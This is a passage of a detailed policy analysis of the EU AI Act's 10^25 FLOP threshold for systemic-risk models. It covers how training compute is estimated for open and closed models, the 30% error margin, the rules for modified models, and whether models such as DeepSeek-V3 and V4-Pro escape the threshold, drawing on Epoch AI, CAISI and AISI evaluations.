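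The AI Office's draft had closed this gap. It presumed that a modifier was the provider of a systemic-risk model if the compute used for the original model and the modification totalled more than 10^25 FLOP, and if the modifier could reasonably be expected to know the original figure. The final guidelines drop this test. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that such a modification significantly changed the model's systemic risk, but a modifier could no longer tell this by adding the two compute figures.

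The final rule is also more lenient towards companies that modify very large models. The draft set a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for modifying systemic-risk models, while the final rule sets it at a third of the original model's compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use more compute to modify it than the Act's 10^25 threshold without meeting the criterion. The Commission defends a relative rule because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. That is a fair reason not to penalise changes to large models, but it does not explain why 10^25 FLOP of additional training should attract less scrutiny than 10^25 FLOP used to train a new model.

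If a modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the mark becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, that is a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Alibaba published the size of Qwen2.5-72B's dataset, so a company can train the model on about 6 trillion more tokens before it reaches the mark and takes on the paperwork that follows. If Alibaba had not published the size and the company could not estimate it, the company would reach the mark after about 77 billion tokens.

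A new provider may also face an earlier deadline than the original provider. According to DLA Piper, companies that become providers by modifying a model must comply immediately. If Alibaba added 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP to Qwen2.5-72B, it could argue that this was still the model it released in 2024 and that it had until August 2027 to comply. Another company that did the same training could not make that argument.

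The one-third rule may miss most of the modifications that matter. DLA Piper reports seeing fine-tuning rapidly change a model's capabilities with a modest amount of data and far less than a third of the original compute. DeepSeek-R1 made large gains in mathematics over V3, yet another company building it from V3's published parameters would have used only about 6% of V3's original training compute.

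## Models whose compute can only be estimated

Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba published enough about their models for anyone to calculate most of the training compute. Developers of closed models rarely publish that much, so outsiders estimate it from prices, chips, remarks in interviews and test scores. Providers have much better information, but they must also allow for some error. Even a modest error can change the classification of a model close to 10^25 FLOP.

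### Where a 30% error matters

Under the European Commission's 30% margin, an estimate of E can stand for a true value anywhere from 0.7E to 1.3E. That range includes the threshold when:

0.7 · E < 10^25 < 1.3 · E

The lower limit for E is 10^25 ÷ 1.3, or about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the upper limit is 10^25 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP. The band extends further above the threshold than below it because the margin is a percentage of the estimate, so higher estimates have wider margins. If the Commission had measured the error against the true value instead, the band would run from 7.0 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

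An estimate of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would be acceptable even if the true figure were 1.28 × 10^25. A model can therefore exceed the threshold by more than a quarter without its provider having to notify the Commission, as long as the provider made the estimate in good faith.

The provider may also choose its estimation method. For Llama 3.1 405B, the hardware method gave a result 10% to 25% higher than 6PD. With the same gap, a provider whose 6PD estimate was 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP would get 9.9 × 10^24 to 1.13 × 10^25 from its chip-hours. Either method could satisfy the guidelines, and the provider does not have to report the higher result. But it must document its method, assumptions and uncertainty, so the Commission could later ask why it preferred the lower figure.

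### Seven models in the band

Epoch AI's estimates put at least seven well-known models inside the band:

| Model | Developer | Estimate (FLOP) | Range with a 30% error | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 1.2 × 10^25 | 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^25 | parameters and tokens |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 1.1 × 10^25 | 0.77 to 1.43 × 10^25 | parameters and tokens |
| Metabrain | Aramco | 1.1 × 10^25 | 0.77 to 1.43 × 10^25 | parameters and tokens |
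| Mistral Large | Mistral | 1.1 × 10^25 | 0.77 to 1.43 × 10^25 | training cost |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | 1.0 × 10^25 | 0.70 to 1.30 × 10^25 | developer's announcement |
| Inflection-2.5 | Inflection AI | 1.0 × 10^25 | 0.70 to 1.30 × 10^25 | comparison with two other models |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 7.8 × 10^24 | 0.55 to 1.01 × 10^25 | parameters and tokens |

These estimates are usually lower than the legal total. A 6PD count omits most of the computation in attention, and Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately from its main figure. The legal total includes both, along with the compute used to generate private synthetic data. GLM-4, Pangu Ultra and Metabrain are therefore probably above the threshold if their parameter and token counts are right. Epoch AI rates its estimate for Metabrain as less precise than those for the other two.

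Inflection-2 is the closest case. Inflection AI, an American start-up, gave the training compute as 10^25 FLOP when it announced the model. Epoch's list includes Inflection-2 because the list covers models with "at least" 10^25 FLOP, but the Act's presumption applies only above 10^25. The announced figure is too round to show whether the model exceeded that threshold, although Inflection's own records might.

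Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Epoch raised the figure to 1.0 × 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 outperforms Inflection-2 on a range of benchmarks, and it assumed the better model used at least as much compute.

This assumption seems weak, since DeepSeek-V3 outperformed Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute. But the 40% figure is not much more reliable. OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute, so Inflection may have been guessing too, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. If GPT-4 took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, only 19% more than Epoch's estimate, 40% of it would be exactly 10^25. Inflection-2.5 was probably a little below the threshold, but nobody outside the company can be very confident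 of that.

For Mistral Large, Epoch AI started from the known cost of training and a price charged by Scaleway, a company that rents out chips. The calculation is the hardware method with one more step:

C = (budget ÷ price per chip-hour) · 3,600 · H · U

The estimate depends heavily on the price of a GPU-hour. For example, using round numbers rather than Mistral's own, $15 million spent on H100s at 40% utilisation would pay for 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at $2 per GPU-hour, but only 7.1 × 10^24 at $3. Mistral Large could easily be on either side of the 10^25 threshold.

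### How good an outside estimate can be

When a developer reports its training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise, it prefers to estimate compute by counting operations from the model's design and training data. When it estimates from hardware instead, it treats utilisation of 30% to 50% as typical for large runs.

Some runs fall well outside this range. *EngGPT2* (2026), a paper on a small language model, reports 21% utilisation in pre-training, 14% in training on long texts and well below 10% in post-training, where the model spends much of its time generating text. Estimating the pre-training compute from chip-hours and an assumed 50% utilisation would have given a figure 2.4 times too high.

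Missing details about the number format can cause even larger errors. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one chip. Its developers did not report the arithmetic precision or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units, so estimates of its compute could differ by a factor of four.

Epoch grades each record in its database by its most uncertain figure. There should be a 90% probability that a "confident" figure is within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 30. For the whole range to lie above the threshold, a confident estimate has to exceed 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a likely one 10^26 and a speculative one about 3 × 10^26.

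Epoch gives the same grade to a model whose developer published every relevant number as to one whose utilisation Epoch had to guess, so the true error for some "confident" records is much smaller than a factor of 3. But even the best grade allows a much larger error than the 30% that the Commission expects from providers.

### Thirty-three models above the threshold, as of mid-2025

Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP. It identified another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out. Some of these have an estimated range that overlaps the threshold. Others have too little information for any estimate, but have good test results and a well-funded developer.

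The list is out of date. Its text refers to mid-2025, and nearly all its models came out between 2023 and then. Grok 4 and GPT-5, released in July and August 2025, are missing, and Llama 4 Behemoth is listed as still in training. Epoch has kept adding models to its database, but there does not seem to be a newer list. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows no such count among its publications from early November to early December 2026. The number of models above the threshold is probably much higher than 33 now.

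To find candidates, Epoch AI reviewed all recent releases from seven companies with enough chips for very large training runs: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. It then searched leaderboards for models from other developers that performed as well as the weakest models known to be above the threshold, such as the original GPT-4. It also checked the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This search could miss a model that used a lot of compute but performed badly, especially if few people downloaded it.

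The evidence for the 33 varies widely:

| Epoch's rating | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 9 | Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B, Doubao-pro, Grok-3 |
| Low-precision | 14 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2 |
| Speculative | 10 | Claude Opus 4, o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 3 |

Eight of the ten speculative entries have no compute figure, only a judgement that the model was above the threshold. The list is useful evidence of roughly how many models had reached that scale, but for most individual models it would not be enough to decide a legal dispute.

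### Inferring compute from test scores

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch may work backwards from a model's test scores. The method relies on the fact that models trained with more compute tend to score higher. For each benchmark, Epoch takes models whose compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve to their scores. A simple version of such a curve is:

s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(log C − m)))

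Here s is the score as a fraction, C is the training compute, k sets how steep the curve is, and m is the value of log C at which a model scores 50%. Solving for the compute gives:

log C = m + (1 ÷ k) · ln[s ÷ (1 − s)]

Epoch reads off a compute figure for each benchmark on which the undisclosed model has a score, and takes the median.

The estimate becomes less reliable as scores approach 100%, because the curve flattens out. On the simple curve above, a rise from 88% to 90% implies a change in log C about two and a half times as large as a rise from 50% to 52% does. Small differences in how developers run a test can then change the estimate a lot.

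Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models whose compute is known, one model or family at a time, and estimating them from the rest:

| Model left out | Known compute | Estimate | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
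| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. An average error of that size is respectable for a rough picture of trends in AI, but the direction of the errors is more worrying for classification. The method overestimated the compute of all four models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and it put two of them, Qwen2.5-72B and the middle Llama 3 model, above the threshold. It correctly placed Llama 3.1 405B, the only model in the test that was above the threshold. Seven estimates are too few to establish a general bias.

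However, there is good reason to expect overestimates. The curve shows how much compute the reference models needed to reach a given score. A model built with better algorithms or data needs less compute to reach the same score, so the method's estimate is too high. DeepSeek-V2, which had the largest error in the test, was a mixture-of-experts model from a developer that was particularly good at reducing the computation its models needed.

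Epoch tried to reduce this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. That helps for models from the same period, but efficiency keeps improving, so Epoch did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models whose compute it was estimating.

The estimation error is large enough that some of these models could fall below the threshold. Epoch AI puts Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP each. If those estimates were too high by the average error factor of 2.2, the true figure for both would be 7.3 × 10^24. GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25, would stay above the threshold if its estimate were too high by a factor of 2.2, but not by a factor of 5.0. Among the language models that Epoch estimated mainly from scores, only GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, would still be above the threshold after an error of 5.0.

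### Closed models and indirect evidence

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably above the threshold, and it is one of the better-supported cases because there is evidence from both its test scores and its training cost. Its test scores suggest 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that it cost "a few $10M's to train". At $2 an hour per H100 and 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, so $30 million would pay for about 2.1 × 10^25. At $3 an hour, $20 million would pay for only 9.5 × 10^24, but that assumes both a low reading of "a few" and a high price.

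Amodei added that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in the training, which makes it unlikely that the legal count should include hidden compute from a large teacher model. Epoch AI used a similar remark about cost to estimate that the next version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The low end of that range is just above the threshold.

Epoch does not use test scores to estimate the compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. Some of their performance comes from computation after training, and reinforcement learning can raise scores sharply for little compute, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. On a curve fitted to ordinary models, such a rise would correspond to an enormous increase in training compute.

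Epoch AI places o1 and o3 above the threshold because OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and had enough chips to train at that scale. It considers o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini likely to be below the threshold because they are smaller. This is plausible, since a model with 20 billion active parameters would need about 83 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP by the 6PD formula. But OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, and capability scores don't reliably distinguish them from the larger ones. For example, o4-mini has 146.9 points and o3 has 147.3 on a 2026 version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

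The reasoning for GPT-4.1 is less convincing. Epoch places it above the threshold because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and because OpenAI had more hardware by the time it came out. But better training methods could have produced the same performance with less compute.

Compute is even harder to estimate for video models because they have no standard benchmarks. Epoch AI uses Meta's Movie Gen as a reference point, for which Meta reported slightly under 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 produced better videos, according to user preference tests and leaderboards, and both companies had more than enough chips for a run of that size. Epoch therefore judges that both models, and the later Veo 3, are probably above the threshold. It could not rule out that two Chinese competitors, Kling and Seedance, are also above it.

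For these models, quality is weak evidence of training compute. The image model Recraft V3 ranked near the top of the leaderboards even though its developer probably lacked the resources for a run of 10^25 FLOP. A video model could also rank that high with less compute than the threshold.

### Models released since the list

Test scores have become an even worse guide to compute since mid-2025, as the figures from Epoch AI show:

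| Model | Released | Index score | Estimated compute | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10^25 | speculative |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10^24 | likely |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | speculative |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10^24 | likely |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 144.9 | 1.5 × 10^25 | speculative |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 144.6 | 4.4 × 10^24 | likely |

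The scores are within six points of one another and their margins of error overlap, but the estimates of compute differ by a factor of almost 120. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, notes that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements.

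Qwen3-Max is the most obvious borderline model in the table. Its estimate is just outside the band for a 30% error, but the estimate is graded speculative, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 5 × 10^23 to 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Alibaba could settle the question by publishing the number of active parameters and training tokens.

For the leading closed models of 2026, outsiders often have no compute estimate. Epoch AI's data include no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, released 14 months earlier, as the largest known training run, although it estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. Developers seem more likely to have trained larger models without disclosing it than to have spent more of their compute on things other than pre-training.

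The missing figures matter less for these models than for smaller ones, because a model that was among the best in the world at release would meet the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities whatever its compute. Models like GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 148.7 on the same index, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 156.3, level with Claude Opus 4.7, are much harder to classify. Developers usually design such models to be cheap to run, which suggests few active parameters, but they may train them on a lot of data or distil them from larger models. The public evidence does not show which side of the threshold they are on.

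### What providers disclose to the public and to the Commission

Some developers far below the threshold publish more than the leading companies do. *Thomson* (2026) uses both of the Commission's methods, counting only active parameters for its mixture-of-experts models, and estimates about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger one. The paper also gives a ceiling of 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which assumes that the chips ran at their full rated speed throughout. Such a ceiling can show that a run was below the threshold without an estimate of utilisation. However, the paper's title describes "continual learning of frontier models", and if the developer started from another company's parameters, the legal total would also include the compute used to train those parameters.

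*EngGPT2* breaks its total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP down by training phase. Disclosing compute is easy at this scale because the total is only about 1/175 of the threshold. A provider close to 10^25 FLOP has more reason to withhold the figure, which could bring extra duties and would reveal something to competitors about how it trains its models.

The European Commission is entitled to better information than the public. A provider notifying it of a model above the threshold should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how it calculated the estimate, including any approximations. Article 52(6), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets, but does not require it to publish compute figures.

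A provider that estimates its model at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission, so the Commission may not see the estimate unless it asks. The AI Office can now demand the estimate and obtain access to models for evaluation, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Outside estimates could help the office decide which providers to ask.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that compute thresholds in several jurisdictions rely on self-reported figures. Outside estimates can reveal only large errors in those figures. If a provider reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that had actually taken 10^26, the model's test scores and the provider's spending and chip purchases might well reveal the error. The same evidence could not show that the true figure was 1.1 × 10^25, only 22% higher than reported. To check that, the Commission would need the provider's own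 records of chip-hours, utilisation and training tokens.

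## Whether DeepSeek-V3 shows that the threshold misses capable models

Better disclosure would settle most disputes about closed models. It would not settle the one about DeepSeek-V3, whose compute is fairly well known. A critic of the 10^25 FLOP threshold can use the model to build an argument in four steps:

1. V3's training compute was below the threshold on any sound count.
2. V3 performed as well as models above the threshold.
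3. The systemic-risk class exists to cover models with such capabilities.
4. The threshold is therefore under-inclusive, meaning that it leaves out models the rule is meant to catch.

The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 is well supported. The other steps in the argument need more care, because V3 matched its rivals on some kinds of test but not necessarily on others, and because the Act compares a model with the most advanced models of its time.

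### Capability borrowed from larger models

The best estimates of V3's compute are less than half the threshold, and no plausible amount of hidden synthetic data would bring the total up to it. But a model can learn from the output of larger models. V3's pre-training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's compute may account for some of V3's ability.

Later Chinese models face the same suspicion. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry, a security firm, suggested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. American developers also train on other companies' output. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, a model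 from the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model.

Even if distillation explains how a model below the threshold became capable, the model is still capable. The European Commission also excludes the compute used to train a teacher model from the student's count. If distillation explains much of V3's capability, the threshold's problem extends well beyond V3, since many developers can use the same method.

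### Level on knowledge tests, behind on cyberattacks

V3 matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. None of these benchmarks measures the dangers that the systemic-risk class is meant to address, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is a government body that tests AI models. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in 2025, it found that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Later that year CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot, and published scores for several models side by side:

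| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | general knowledge | 89.8% | 89.0% | 89.3% | 85.5% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 86.9% | 79.3% | 83.8% | 71.2% |
| SMT 2025 | competition mathematics | 91.8% | 86.2% | 93.1% | 82.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing faults in real software | 63.0% | 54.8% | 56.2% | 42.6% |
| CVE-Bench | exploiting known software flaws | 65.6% | 36.7% | 50.5% | 42.2% |
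| Cybench | hacking exercises | 73.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 49.5% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 both came out in August 2025. V3.1 scored less than one point below GPT-5 on general knowledge but more than 33 points below it on hacking exercises. DeepSeek-R1, which shares V3's base model, scored 87.5% on MMLU-Pro and 16.7% on Cybench. A model can therefore match the leading models on the tests that developers usually advertise and still be much less useful to an attacker.

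Models trained with less compute are not always weak at hacking, though. OpenAI's gpt-oss is probably below the threshold too, and it scored slightly higher on Cybench than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which got 46.9%. Epoch AI places Opus 4 above the threshold but gives no compute figure for it.

These results are only indirect evidence about V3 at its release. CAISI's table omits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, V3's rivals at the time, so it cannot show whether V3 matched them at hacking.

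There is even less evidence on biology. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, a commentary on the web forum LessWrong, complains that nobody seems to run standard biological-risk tests on open models. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions in 2026 and measured how often and in how much detail the model answered, but not whether the answers were correct.

### The most advanced models in December 2024

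Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced models", and neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly the most advanced model when V3 came out. OpenAI had released the full version of its reasoning model o1 three weeks earlier. DeepSeek's R1 paper reports that o1 scored 79.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 75.7% on GPQA Diamond. V3 scored 39.2% and 59.1%.

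"Most advanced" fits o1 better than the models o1 had overtaken, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If o1 is the standard, V3 did not meet the definition, and the threshold correctly excluded it. The definition does use the plural, though, so one could read it as covering a leading group that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 could then reasonably be said to have high-impact capabilities, at least in mathematics.

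R1 is a better example than V3 for critics of the threshold. R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, close to OpenAI's o1 on both. OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, but did not release it until April. For a few months, a model trained with about a third of the threshold's compute was near the top of the field in mathematics and science.

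Another version of the argument does not depend on the definition. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4 is above the threshold, but V3 was clearly the stronger model. A rule that puts GPT-4 in the stricter class and leaves V3 out does not sort them by capability. This criticism is fair, but it does not show that the Commission should add V3, because removing GPT-4 would make the rule just as consistent.

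### Open models since DeepSeek-V3

One model could be a fluke, but several other developers have since released strong models with parameters that anyone can download and counts below 10^25 FLOP. The table applies the 6PD formula to each developer's own figures, with active parameters only:

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
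| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

All the models except V4-Pro would stay below the threshold even if their training compute were 30% higher than estimated. GLM-5 is the closest to the threshold of those below it. If attention and post-training each added 10% to its estimate, its total would be about 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the threshold, but a further 30% would put it above.

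Each of these models ranked high when it came out. Alibaba presented Qwen3-235B as competitive with o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on a model with a trillion total parameters, describes training on real and simulated agent tasks. Moonshot considered the model the best open one that did not reason at length before answering.

Z.ai's report, *GLM-5* (2026), states that the model scored 50 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and was the first open model to score that high. Z.ai also found it comparable, on average across eight benchmarks, to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and better than Gemini 3 Pro. Those three were among the best models in the world at the time, so GLM-5 is stronger evidence than V3 that the threshold misses capable models, if one accepts the developer's tests.

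Outside tests of Kimi K2 Thinking gave mixed results, which is a reason for caution. In November 2025, it came second in the world on Artificial Analysis's ranking, just behind GPT-5, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025). CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek-V3.1 and found it behind both GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4 on multi-step cyber and software tasks.

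Newer versions have needed more compute. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens, which brings the 6PD count to 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. For Kimi K3, released in July 2026, it started a much larger design. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, so the count passes the threshold after:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and K2.5 on about 30 trillion in all. K3 is very probably above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because Moonshot could have kept it below only by training it on hardly more text than K2. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index at release, with 57 points, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* (2026).

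### DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 3% below the threshold

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the closest case among these models, and the published figures are good enough to work through it:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.70 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP short of the threshold. The rounding in DeepSeek's figures can't close the gap by itself. At the most the rounding allows, 49.5 billion active parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens, the count is still 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP.

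The formula omits most of the computation in attention, and including it could change whether V4 crosses the threshold. The estimate's gap from the threshold is about 9 billion operations per token over 33 trillion tokens. Attention added about 28 billion operations per token in V3's pre-training. V4 needs less because it compresses the data it stores about earlier tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two kinds of layer, one that merges every 4 tokens into one entry and one that merges every 128. Both also use the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

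In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, where training began, a token has 2,048 earlier ones on average. It therefore looks at about 512 + 128 = 640 entries in a layer of the lighter kind and 16 + 128 = 144 in a layer of the heavier kind. V4-Pro has about 30 layers of the lighter kind and 31 of the heavier, and each makes 128 parallel comparisons with 512 numbers apiece. The operations per token are roughly:

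3 × 4 × 128 × 512 × (30 × 640 + 31 × 144) ≈ 1.9 × 10^10

The factor of 4 comes from a multiplication and an addition in each of two steps, comparing the token with an entry and then drawing information from it. The factor of 3 accounts for the forward and backward passes. Attention would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP over the whole run, twice the gap.

This estimate is rough. DeepSeek stopped tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence, which would lower the estimate, perhaps by more than half if most documents were short. DeepSeek also lengthened the sequences in stages to a million tokens, which would raise the estimate. The extra module that predicts one token further ahead, which made no difference to V3's classification, could add a few per cent.

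Post-training makes a total above the threshold more likely. DeepSeek says that V4's post-training pipeline largely mirrors V3.2's, so post-training may well have taken a similar share of V4's compute.

| What the count includes | Total for V4-Pro |
|---|---|
| 6PD only | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| 6PD and attention | about 1.03 × 10^25 |
| 6PD and post-training at R1's share, 5.5% | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| 6PD and post-training at V3.2's share, 10% | 1.07 × 10^25 |
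| 6PD, attention and post-training at 10% | about 1.13 × 10^25 |

DeepSeek could try to exclude much of the post-training from the count, because it used more than ten specialist models to teach the final one. If only the last stage counted, each token would take about ten operations per active parameter, as in R1-Zero's training. The final model would have to generate about 600 billion tokens in this stage alone to close the gap. That seems like a lot, since R1-Zero generated at most 211 billion in its entire training.

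V4-Pro is still probably above the threshold, because attention and the extra module seem likely to cover the gap even without counting post-training. The Commission allows a 30% error, so DeepSeek could defend an estimate on either side of the threshold if its method were sound. But an estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP would not be sound, because it leaves out post-training that the law plainly counts.

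### Four to eight months behind

If V4-Pro and K3 are above the threshold, it misses fewer of today's strongest open models than the V3 example suggests. How much the models it still misses matter depends on how close they come to the leading models, which two governments have measured.

CAISI (2026) tested V4-Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not easily train on. It combined the results with a method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together:

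p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI treats a model's chance of solving a task as depending on the model's ability and the task's difficulty. It expresses ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800, GPT-5.4 mini 749, Claude Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore about 14 times V4-Pro's.

CAISI concluded that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading models and performed similarly to GPT-5. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but DeepSeek estimated that its reasoning was three to six months behind the leading models.

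In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the next strong open model with V4-Pro and two closed American ones:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 91% | 90% | 96% | 93% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing faults in real software | 75% | 74% | 81% | 90% |
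| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 42% | 44% | 78% | 80% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking exercises | 39% | 32% | 71% | 66% |
| ExploitBench | building attacks on a browser component | 21% | not tested | 41% | 57% |

As in 2025, the open models are nearly level in science and mathematics, where scores are close to the maximum. They are far behind in hacking and on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot prepare for it.

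CAISI, an American agency, has some interest in showing an American lead, but it fixed its benchmarks for V4-Pro in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a gap, though a smaller one. It gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, on the short tasks, and Opus 4.5, then almost seven months old, on the network attack. V4-Pro did about as well as the then five-month-old Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the network attack.

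However, Graphistry and another security firm, Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. CAISI's results may look worse because finding a flaw is often easier than building a working attack on it.

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the best models. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so in about half of the 41 cases.

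These models lagged by four to eight months, so better ones were already available and most would not meet a strict reading of Article 3(64). The threshold therefore mostly misses models that the Act's definition would also exclude.

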